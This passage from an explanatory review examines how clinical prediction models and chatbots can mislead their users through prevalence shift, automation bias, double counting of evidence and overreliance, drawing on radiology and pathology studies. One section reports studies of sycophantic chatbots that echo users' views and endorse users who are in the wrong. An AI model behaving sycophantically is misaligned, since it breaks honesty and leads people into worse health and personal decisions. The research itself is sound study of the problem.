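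A doctor who knows from a large trial that each unit adds a month, but has only a vague idea of past doses, would avoid this harm. On seeing 16 months, the doctor would conclude that past patients must have received about 12 units. The harm arises when people trust a false belief about past patients more than a true belief about the treatment. That seems more likely when a treatment has little trial evidence, though the simulation cannot show how common it is.

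### Why calibration and better reasoning do not solve the problem

The prediction in the example is correct and would pass a calibration test, because past patients of this weight did live for 16 months on average. But it determines only the product of dose and effect. The same prediction would result from 12 units that each added one month or 24 units that each added half a month.

Nyberg and colleagues give a starker example with two possible worlds. In one, past patients received on average one unit more than the standard dose, and each extra unit improves the outcome by one point. In the other, they received on average one unit less, and each extra unit worsens the outcome by one point. The best prediction for every patient is the same in both worlds and perfectly calibrated, but the right treatment is the opposite. In the first world, a user who is certain that past patients received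 the second world's doses starts out choosing the better treatment, then sees the accurate prediction and switches to the worse one. A user who also knows the real average dose chooses the better treatment after seeing the same prediction.

Calibration tests can even make a more useful model look worse. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of cardiovascular models, notes that a model of untreated risk will seem to overestimate risk when researchers test it on patients who received the treatment. In the dialysis example, a model that correctly estimated a 60% risk of death without transplants would look badly calibrated in a hospital that performs transplants, where 43% of such patients die.

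Nyberg and colleagues conclude that users cannot avoid this kind of harm by being more rational. The user who gave the low dose applied Bayes' rule correctly to a false belief, while a careless user who ignored the prediction would have given the right dose. They also conclude that the same kind of harm could equally affect an AI agent that learns from another model's predictions.

Seeing more predictions might reveal the user's mistake. In the simplified example, suppose the model predicts 16.5 months for a second patient, with a weight of 100. This patient would live only 2 months without the drug, so the user has to attribute 14.5 months to the drug, compared with 12 for the first patient. If the user knows that past doses rose by 0.125 units for each unit of weight, then past patients of the second patient's weight received 2.5 units more than those of the first's. Those 2.5 units added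 2.5 months, so the effect must be one month per unit, and the past dose cannot have been 26 units, as the user believed. But in the example of the two worlds, past doses did not depend on the patient's characteristics, so no number of predictions would reveal the mistake.

The simulation stops after a single prediction, so it does not show how often users would recover in this way. It also uses only linear models and invented data, and it assumes that the treatment works equally well for everyone. The simulated user is perfectly rational so that any harm can be traced to the false belief rather than to poor reasoning. The study therefore shows that one false belief can be enough to make an accurate prediction harmful. It contains no evidence on whether real doctors revise their view of a treatment after seeing a prediction.

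### When the condition is rarer than in the training data

A diagnostic model estimates whether a patient already has a disease, so the user does not have to guess how a treatment affected the outcome. But the user still has to know how common the disease was in the training data.

Suppose that a model built where 20% of patients had the disease gives a patient a probability of 50%. The odds have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, so the patient's signs carry a likelihood ratio of 4. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, the odds start at 2:98 and rise to 8:98, a probability of about 7.5%. A doctor there who takes the 50% at face value overestimates the risk almost sevenfold. The general rule, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives in a similar form, is

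local odds = model's odds × (odds of disease locally ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

Large mismatches are common because developers often deliberately add extra cases of a rare disease to the training data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes this as an even more common cause of the problem than real differences between populations. If half of the training patients had the disease, an output of 90% implies a likelihood ratio of 9, which gives a probability of only 8.3% where 1% of people have the disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension* calls this the "prevalence trap". Many models for detecting high blood pressure in the lungs were trained on artificially balanced data, but a screening programme would use them where fewer than 1% of people have the condition. Even a model that correctly clears 90% of healthy people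 would then raise about ten false alarms for each real case.

Correcting a model's output for a new setting takes little data. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them on samples in which the classes were increasingly unequal. Calibration got worse as the samples differed more from the development data. When they adjusted the networks using only an estimate of how common each class was in the new setting, the calibration error stayed close to zero, even if the estimate was slightly off. The penalty score for wrong decisions fell by 25% on average. Yet only one of 53 research papers that had used the same data mentioned recalibrating a model.

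Correcting a base rate differs from correcting for past treatment because a hospital can do it without knowing what effect any treatment has. A diagnostic model that is well calibrated on the hospital's own patients needs no further correction.

The correction assumes that the disease causes the signs the model detects, which Godau and colleagues tell users to check first. It also assumes that each sign is as frequent in the clinic as in the training data, both among people who have the disease and among people who do not. Differences in severity often make this second assumption false. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a test for bacterial infection. Researchers might first evaluate it on clearly infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and uninfected patients from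 the orthopaedic clinic. Because these groups are easy to tell apart, the test detects 97% of infections and clears 97% of uninfected patients, a likelihood ratio of about 32. In the general population, where more cases are borderline, it detects 72% and clears 92%, a ratio of 9.

If 10% of a family doctor's patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, the hospital figures imply that a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. The real chance is 50%, so the doctor gets the wrong answer despite using the right base rate. Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that a test's error rates varied with how common the disease was. Correcting for the base rate is therefore much better than nothing, but it often removes only part of the error.

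Doctors may not know their local base rate either. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave written cases to 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them still in residency. For a woman with symptoms of pneumonia, their median estimate of the probability of pneumonia before any test was 80%, while the evidence supported 25–42%. For a 45-year-old woman with no breast cancer symptoms or special risk factors, their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer was 5%, while the evidence supported 0.2–0.3%. Most of their overestimates after a test came from these high initial estimates, although some practitioners also gave the test result too much weight. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports similar errors among 414 doctors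 in Istanbul.

Such errors would undo much of the correction. In the clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, a doctor who believes that 10% do would calculate a probability of 31% from the likelihood ratio of 4, instead of the correct 7.5%. Doctors may also unknowingly repeat an adjustment that the software has already made for the clinic, which would reduce the correct 7.5% to about 0.7%. It is safer for the hospital to adjust the output once, within the software, and tell users that it has done so.

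With a chatbot, there may be no training data for the task that would give us a base rate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) suggests estimating an "implicit prior" by averaging the probabilities that a general-purpose model gives across a sample of cases. If a chatbot gave headaches a 20% chance of a dangerous cause on average, we could use 20% in the formula as if it were the rate in the training data. This average is only a stand-in for a real base rate, and if the model gave a diagnosis a probability of zero, rescaling would leave it at zero. The method also requires numerical answers for many cases, so a person at home with one headache and the answer "more likely a migraine" can't make the correction.

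### Documentation, training and audits

The most direct remedy is to tell users what they would otherwise have to guess. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for publishing prediction models, developers should describe the treatments that patients received and how the model handled them. Nyberg and colleagues note that this would reduce the uncertainty that causes harm in their simulation. Their simulated user already knew the type of model, its inputs and the number of training patients, but still made the mistake because the user didn't know the usual dose. Users of a diagnostic model would similarly need to know how common the disease was in the training data, how severe the cases were and whether the developers had already adjusted the output.

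The United States is moving away from requiring such disclosure. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 certified health record software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it offers, including the data the tool learned from, its intended population and its performance. In October 2026 the federal health technology office, ONC, issued a rule that ends this requirement. ONC describes the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), as part of a wider effort to reduce burdens on developers and healthcare providers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it first proposed the change.

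That objection is partly right. The simulation shows that the right fact can correct a decision, but not that busy doctors would read 31 attributes, find that fact and use it correctly. A general description of the training data might not even mention past doses. Still, weak evidence that the labels helped is a better reason to make them shorter and more relevant than to remove them, because without any disclosure even a careful user has to guess what the data contained.

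Training could give users the few facts that matter most. Nyberg and colleagues propose identifying these facts through an audit before a hospital starts using a model. The auditors would first ask future users what they believe about past treatment, past patients and the treatment effect. They would then simulate each user's decisions with and without the model, identify the users whose patients would do worse with it, find the belief responsible, and adapt the training to correct that belief.

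The audit might show that a false belief is harmless, as with the patients' weights in the well-fitted model, in which case nobody needs to spend time correcting it. But it depends on people updating their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and its designers accept that this would first have to be tested on human users. It also requires people to state their beliefs as probabilities, and Morgan and colleagues report that their respondents' comments suggested that practitioners often do not think in probabilities.

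To identify false beliefs, the auditors would also need to know the truth about past treatment. If they do know it, they can tell every user, and the audit mainly helps them decide what to emphasise. If the records are detailed enough, developers could instead give a separate prediction for each dose, so that users need not infer the drug's effect. Nyberg and colleagues have not yet extended their simulation to such models, so we don't know which false beliefs could still do harm.

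## Combining a prediction with one's own judgement

Even a user who fully understands a prediction has to combine it with what they know about the case. They may give it too much or too little weight, and they may count the same evidence twice, because the model has often used some of the evidence they used. Giving the prediction too little weight loses some of its benefit, but double counting can make a decision worse than it would have been without the model.

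### Giving the prediction the wrong weight

Agarwal and colleagues describe both errors with an equation that adapts earlier work by the economist David Grether:

log(final odds) = b × log(LR) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the odds that a doctor would give without the model, and LR is the likelihood ratio of the model's prediction. The weight b applies to the model's information and the weight d to the doctor's own. Under Bayes' rule both are 1. Without logarithms, the equation is

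final odds = LRᵇ × (own odds)ᵈ

A doctor with b greater than d shows automation bias, and one with b less than d shows automation neglect.

Suppose a doctor treats patients whose probability of disease is above 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The doctor's own evidence gives odds of 3 to 1 (75%), and a model that used entirely different evidence adds a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct odds are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1 (90%), so the doctor should treat. If the doctor gives the model half the proper weight (b = 0.5, d = 1), the odds are 3 × √3 = 5.2 to 1 (84%), and the doctor still treats. With a weight of 0.2, the doctor reaches 79% and does not treat, which is the same decision the doctor would have made without the model.

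Automation neglect with d = 1 never leads to a worse choice than having no model. The doctor's final odds always lie between their own odds and the correct odds, so they change their decision only when the correct odds also justify the change. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for every treatment threshold.

Automation bias, here giving the model too much weight, can lead to a worse decision than the doctor would have made alone. Suppose the doctor's own odds are 2 to 1 (67%) and the model's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The correct combined odds are 3 to 1 (75%), but a doctor who gives the model double weight gets 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 to 1 (82%). If the threshold for treatment lies between 75% and 82%, this doctor treats the patient by mistake, but would have correctly withheld treatment without the model.

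The guarantee also fails if seeing a prediction makes doctors discount their own evidence. A doctor whose own evidence gives odds of 4.5 to 1 would treat, and a prediction with a ratio of 1 should leave those odds unchanged. But with d = 0.88, the odds fall to 4.5^0.88 = 3.8 to 1 (79%), and the doctor withholds the treatment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means using the wrong likelihood ratio. The correct ratio compares how often the prediction occurs with and without the disease among patients who look the same to this doctor. A doctor who neglects correlation uses the ratio for patients in general, as if the prediction were unrelated to what the doctor has already seen.

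For example, suppose the odds of disease are even before anyone looks at the X-ray. The doctor and the model detect the same sign, which is three times as common in patients with the disease, so each arrives at 3 to 1 (75%). Because both estimates rest on one sign, 75% is still correct after the doctor sees the prediction. A doctor who treats the two readings as independent multiplies 3 by 3 and gets 9 to 1 (90%), which crosses the 80% threshold.

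A threshold of 80% makes sense if treating a healthy patient does four times as much harm as leaving a sick one untreated. Of 100 patients like this one, 75 have the disease. Without the model, the doctor treats none of the 100, which causes 75 units of harm. With the model, the doctor treats all 100, including 25 healthy ones, which causes 25 × 4 = 100 units.

Often the model has seen the same sign and something else besides. The doctor then has to remove the shared part once:

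final odds = prior odds × doctor's ratio × model's ratio ÷ ratio of the shared evidence

(This assumes that the remaining evidence is independent.) In each row below, the doctor alone would say 75%:

| What the model used | Model's own estimate | Correct combined estimate | Estimate if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sign | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| The same sign and another that doubles the odds | 86% | 86% | 95% |
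| The same sign and another that halves the odds | 60% | 60% | 82% |
| A different sign of equal strength | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The third row shows that double counting can move a doctor in the wrong direction. The model's prediction takes into account everything the doctor has seen and is still only 60%, which is a reason for the doctor to be less confident than 75%. But 60% is above the 50% at which both started, so a doctor who treats the prediction as independent takes it as mild support and becomes more confident. Giving the model less weight makes this error smaller, but with b = 0.26 and d = 1 the doctor still rises from 75% to 77%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, whatever weights a person uses, correlation neglect can make some decisions worse than they would be without the model.

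The first and last rows show why the error is hard to avoid. The model gives 75% in both, but the correct answer is 75% in one and 90% in the other. The doctor cannot tell which answer is correct without knowing what the model based its estimate on, and a neural network usually gives only the number.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Radiologists and image-reading models use the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, introduced earlier, is therefore well suited to checking for double counting. Most of the 227 radiologists came from companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and the rest worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They assessed cases drawn from 324 patient records in Stanford's healthcare system.

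In the experiment's four conditions, radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The clinical history included information such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible abnormality and had no access to the clinical history.

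The radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities in each patient and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The researchers measured accuracy against a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, who read all 324 cases with the clinical history but without the AI. An abnormality counted as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%.

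The researchers ran the experiment in three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing a patient again. In the third, another 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The last two versions show how the same radiologist's estimate for the same patient differs with and without a prediction.

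A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists did not achieve this gain when they were given the AI's predictions. Without the AI or the clinical history, their estimates differed from the panel's verdict (counted as 1 or 0) by 0.226 on average. With the AI's predictions, this error was 0.003 higher, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Clinical history reduced the error by 4%.

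The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, which moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Assistance clearly helped when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, but it did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. Too few cases had predictions above 80% to show whether assistance also helped when the probability was high.

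### Why the gains and losses cancelled out

Agarwal and colleagues compared several versions of their equation with the radiologists' estimates. In the best-fitting version, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. The radiologists therefore seem to have made both errors, giving the AI too little weight and neglecting the overlap between its prediction and their own reading.

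Correlation neglect can explain why the AI did harm, which underweighting alone cannot do. On average, radiologists raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although correct updating would have lowered them. The abnormalities were present in about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 30% looks like evidence for disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But a radiologist who already finds the X-ray suspicious should often take 30% as reassurance, because the AI assessed the same image and gave a lower probability than the radiologist would.

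The researchers also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent and gave it full weight:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves it the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

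The large improvement in a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest.

One weakness is that these groups depend partly on the radiologists' unaided estimates. Someone who gives an unusually extreme estimate tends to give a less extreme one the next time, with or without AI, so part of the difference between the groups may not be due to the AI. The same weakness applies to the finding that assistance helped radiologists who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction alone avoids this problem and still shows harm when the prediction is in the middle of the range. When estimating b and d, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same patients to reduce the influence of chance variation.

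The two errors can partly cancel. In the example of the shared sign, a radiologist with the estimated weights would reach 3^0.26 × 3^0.88 = 3.5 to 1, or 78%, which is close to the correct 75%, and the patient would rightly go untreated. If the hospital persuaded this radiologist to give the AI full weight but did not explain the overlap, the estimate would rise to 89% and the patient would be treated by mistake. But if the AI's prediction were based on a different sign, the correct answer would be 90%, and a radiologist who estimated 78% would wrongly leave the patient untreated.

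There is therefore no single right amount of trust for someone who neglects overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a general model. Like Amin and colleagues, it measures overlap by the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The level of trust that makes such a person most accurate depends on the overlap and on how good the AI is, and it can be well below full trust.

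### Objections to the radiology experiment

Agreeing with five experts is not the same as being right, but many of these abnormalities have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can show an enlarged heart. Where tests do exist, relying on their results would bring back the problem of selective labels.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with other standards. They lowered the panel's threshold to 30%, used its average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, excluded cases where the panel did not clearly favor either answer, and replaced the panel with the participants' own average estimates (leaving out the radiologist being assessed). The general pattern of help and harm remained. The average effect of AI without clinical history ranged from about 3% less error (using the panel's average probability) to about 9% more (using the participants'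 estimates from X-rays alone).

The choice of standard affects the claim that the AI was better than most radiologists much more than it affects the finding that the AI brought them no large average benefit. The AI beat 78% of radiologists by the panel's standard, 61% when the unclear cases were left out, and only 43% to 48% by the participants' own standard. That last standard may favour the participants, though, because they score well by agreeing with colleagues who may share their mistakes.

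The AI, CheXpert, is also old, dating from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues first released their study in 2023, although the current version is from August 2026. A newer model might give radiologists more useful information and be uncertain less often, but greater accuracy would not remove the overlap between its evidence and theirs. In the model of Kong and colleagues, a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if more than half of the AI's evidence is shared and the person gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap. This happens because the AI supplies more evidence to count twice. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues cannot show how radiologists would perform with today's tools, but it gives a reason to test those tools with radiologists and not only on their own.

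Limited training might explain these results, although participants did have some preparation. They received written instructions, a video, figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and they had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting. They were also told that the AI used only the X-ray. About 60% had worked with AI tools before, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought this one was inaccurate. Still, this is not equivalent to months of practice with one tool, and Agarwal and colleagues say that longer studies should test whether training or experience would help. Unless it does, they conclude, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

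Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the scans at Stanford, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The order in which they worked through the conditions did not affect the results either. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates and became more accurate. This does not fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of liability might make radiologists willing to raise their estimates but not to lower them.

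The evidence for underweighting is weaker than the evidence for correlation neglect. When the researchers corrected each radiologist's estimates for habitual over- or underconfidence before calculating the weights, the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own information, so the gap almost disappeared. The version of the model with correlation neglect still fitted best.

### When the model knows something different

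AI assistance can work well even when people give it far too little weight, if the person and the AI have little evidence in common. Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two chatbots. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the chatbot's information only about a quarter of the proper weight. That is similar to the radiologists' b of 0.26, though the two studies define the weights differently.

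The estimated overlap was fairly small, so there was little to count twice, and the data don't make clear whether people took the overlap into account. Kong and colleagues estimate that giving the chatbot the right weight would have raised accuracy by another 2.6 points with GPT-4o, the stronger chatbot, and by almost nothing with Llama-3.1-8b, the weaker one.

Developers could therefore try to make a model that complements its users instead of one that scores best on its own. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, a co-author of the radiology study, argues that a slightly weaker AI may help more if its information is independent of what the person already sees. Suppose one model uses the X-ray and detects the sign the doctor has already noticed, with a ratio of 3. Another uses only blood tests the doctor hasn't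 seen, and detects evidence with a ratio of 2. The X-ray model is stronger alone but should add nothing to the doctor's 75%. The blood-test model should raise it to 86%, or odds of 6 to 1. Even a doctor who treats every prediction as independent would use the blood-test model correctly.

This remedy has a limit. Clinical history helped the radiologists and was unavailable to the AI, so training an AI on it would probably make the AI more accurate. But this training would also increase the overlap between the information the AI uses and the information radiologists use, unless the hospital stopped showing radiologists the history.

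### Chatbots that echo the user's view

With a chatbot, the shared evidence may be only the user's own opinion, because chatbots tend to agree with the views users express (sycophancy). If a chatbot would have agreed whether the user was right or wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the user's belief, even though it can look like a second opinion.

Suppose a person with a severe headache thinks there is an 80% chance that it is a migraine and a 20% chance that it is something dangerous. They will go to hospital if they think the chance of danger is above 10%. They tell a chatbot that it is probably a migraine, and the chatbot agrees. If the chatbot judges independently, it might say "migraine" to 90% of people who have one and to 30% of people with something dangerous. Its agreement would then be three times as likely with a migraine as with something dangerous,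 so it would raise the odds of a migraine from 4:1 to 12:1 and reduce the chance of danger to 8%. The person could reasonably stay at home. But if the chatbot just echoes its users, the chance of danger is still 20%, and the person should go to hospital.

If the chatbot echoes users half the time and otherwise judges independently, it agrees with 95% of those who correctly say "migraine" and 65% of those who say it but are in danger. Its agreement therefore divides the odds of danger by only about 1.5, which leaves a 15% chance of danger, still enough to justify going to hospital. Its disagreement is as informative as an independent chatbot's. The independent chatbot disagrees with 10% of users who are right and 70% of those in danger, while the half-sycophantic one disagrees with 5% and 35%, so disagreement from either multiplies the odds of danger by 7. Users should therefore give less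 weight to a sycophantic chatbot's reassurance but still take its warnings seriously.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this kind of false confirmation can happen even to an unbiased user. Their simulated user applies Bayes' rule but assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world, when the chatbot actually picks examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user has stated. If 80 out of 100 such users start by favouring one explanation and 20 another, the group's average belief gets no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more certain of the explanation they stated. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies a similar user and varies how often the chatbot is sycophantic.

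Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was "all even numbers", but a natural first guess is "even numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated their confidence and received a new sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

All the sequences in the scripted conditions obeyed the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without telling them anything false. Suppose someone guesses that the rule is even numbers going up by two, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. This would strongly support the guess if the chatbot had picked even numbers at random, because few random sequences go up by two. But if it picked the sequence to fit the guess, the sequence is no evidence for the guess over the true rule.

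| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. But the difference in discovery rates between chatbots that confirmed guesses and those that contradicted them could have been due to chance. The confidence figures are also somewhat uncertain, because 16% of the group given random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Every participant received sequences from a chatbot, so the experiment shows that some kinds of help are worse than others, but it doesn't show that people would have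 done better alone. Batista and Griffiths add that the puzzle is abstract and has low stakes.

Another experiment, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), similarly found that novices solving problems replaced more of their wrong beliefs with neutral or correct ones with the help of a less sycophantic chatbot than with a more sycophantic one.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined advice about personal conflicts. The 11 AI models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed the user in 51% of a set of cases from an online forum whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong.

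In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of their actions. Compared with the other group, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so the disapproving chatbot could have caused part of the difference. Personal conflicts also have no correct answer that would show which group's judgement had become worse.

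These experiments suggest that people have trouble recognising when a chatbot is just agreeing with them. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and trusted them more than the disapproving ones. In a related experiment with written scenarios, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

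A chatbot's agreement is more informative if the user describes the symptoms and asks for possible causes before offering an opinion, because the chatbot then has less of an opinion to echo. But the wording of a question can also reveal the user's view, as when someone asks whether a headache could be "just a migraine". Batista and Griffiths cite research on search engines which found that people often search for terms such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and do not correct for the one-sided results.

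## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

When a person and a model disagree, the person can err by following the model when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting its advice when it is right (underreliance). The same person can make both errors. Changing how much they trust the model overall usually reduces one error but increases the other, so avoiding both requires the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

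### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a person and a model each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

Working alone, the person scores 70 and the model scores 80. They disagree in 30 cases, and the model is right in 20 of those. If the person keeps their answer whenever the model agrees with it, only the disagreements can change their score.

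A person who cannot tell when the model is right might follow it in 70% of disagreements, chosen at random. They would then be right in 14 of the 20 cases that only the model gets right and 3 of the 10 that only the person gets right. Adding the 60 cases that both get right gives a total of 77, which is better than the person alone but worse than the model. Someone who follows at random does best by always following, which scores 80. Following 80% of the time, to match the model's 80% accuracy, scores only 78.

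To beat the model, the person has to follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Let p be the rate of following it in disagreements where it is right, and q the rate in disagreements where the person is right. Then

score = 60 + 20p + 10(1 − q) = 70 + 20p − 10q

The score exceeds 80 only if 2p − q is greater than 1. It falls below 70, the person's unaided score, if q is more than twice p. Overall trust does not determine the result. Each of these three people follows the model in 18 of the 30 disagreements:

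| Follows the model when it is right (p) | Follows it when it is wrong (q) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 84 |
| 60% | 60% | 76 |
| 40% | 100% | 68 |

A person who is good at spotting wrong advice can also do worse than the model by cautiously rejecting right advice. With p at 50% and q at 10%, the score is 79.

As models improve, it gets harder for a person to outperform them. Suppose a better model is right in 96 cases, including 28 that the person gets wrong, while the person is right in only 2 that the model gets wrong. The person can gain at most 2 correct answers by overruling the model, and can lose up to 28. If the person rightly overrules the model in both of those 2 cases but also rejects right advice twice, they only match the model's accuracy.

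### How researchers measure reliance

To estimate p and q, researchers record a person's initial answer, the advice and the final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI, and 20 of them used this sequence. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong initial answers that people correct after right advice, or p. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of right initial answers that people keep despite wrong advice, or 1 − q.

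Simpler measures can mislead. The switch rate, which is how often people change their answer after seeing the advice, would be identical for the three people in the table. Another common measure counts overreliance whenever the final answer matches wrong advice, even if the person had already given that answer. In the 100-case example, this measure would count someone who never looks at the model as overrelying on it in 10 of the 20 cases where it is wrong. Questionnaires about trust can also mislead. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

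For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A person who changes their estimate from 20% to 30% after receiving advice of 40% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how far the advice moved their estimate, but not whether it moved closer to the truth.

People may rely less on an AI if they have to commit to an answer before seeing its suggestion, according to research cited in *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023). Experiments that use this sequence may therefore understate overreliance in workplaces where the advice comes first. Most of these experiments also test members of the public, as 20 of the 22 reviewed studies did, so the smaller number that test professionals deserve more attention.

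### Professionals who follow wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 560 assisted assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of this line 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgement.

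The 38 cases are 7% of all assisted assessments, whereas q is a share of only those cases in which the model is wrong and the person is right. The 100-case example has ten such cases, so seven overturned judgements would make q 70%. However, some of the 38 reversals may be due to chance, since the experts might have given different estimates two weeks later even without the AI.

The AI nevertheless made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when the experts had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. The two results are compatible because an estimate can get much closer to the truth without crossing the 25% threshold. If the true figure is 45%, changing an estimate from 60% to 50% reduces the average error but does not affect the decision about the DNA test. A hospital that looked only at the average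 error would miss the overturned judgements.

General practitioners had a similar mix of gains and losses in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study in which they diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was right, correct diagnoses rose by 13 percentage points in everyday cases and by 17 in another set. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points, while the doctors' confidence rose by about 6. By these figures, the advice would have to be right roughly 60% to 65% of the time for the gains to outweigh the losses. This estimate is rough because the right and wrong advice were given on different cases.

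Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the chatbot's original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

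The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in three cases. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis in those cases by about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

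Physicians in these studies did not learn how their patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether seeing patients' outcomes would help physicians notice that an AI was wrong. A supposed AI had labelled half of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease as highly sensitive to an unproven drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. Physicians decided whether to give the drug to each patient, and after each decision they saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

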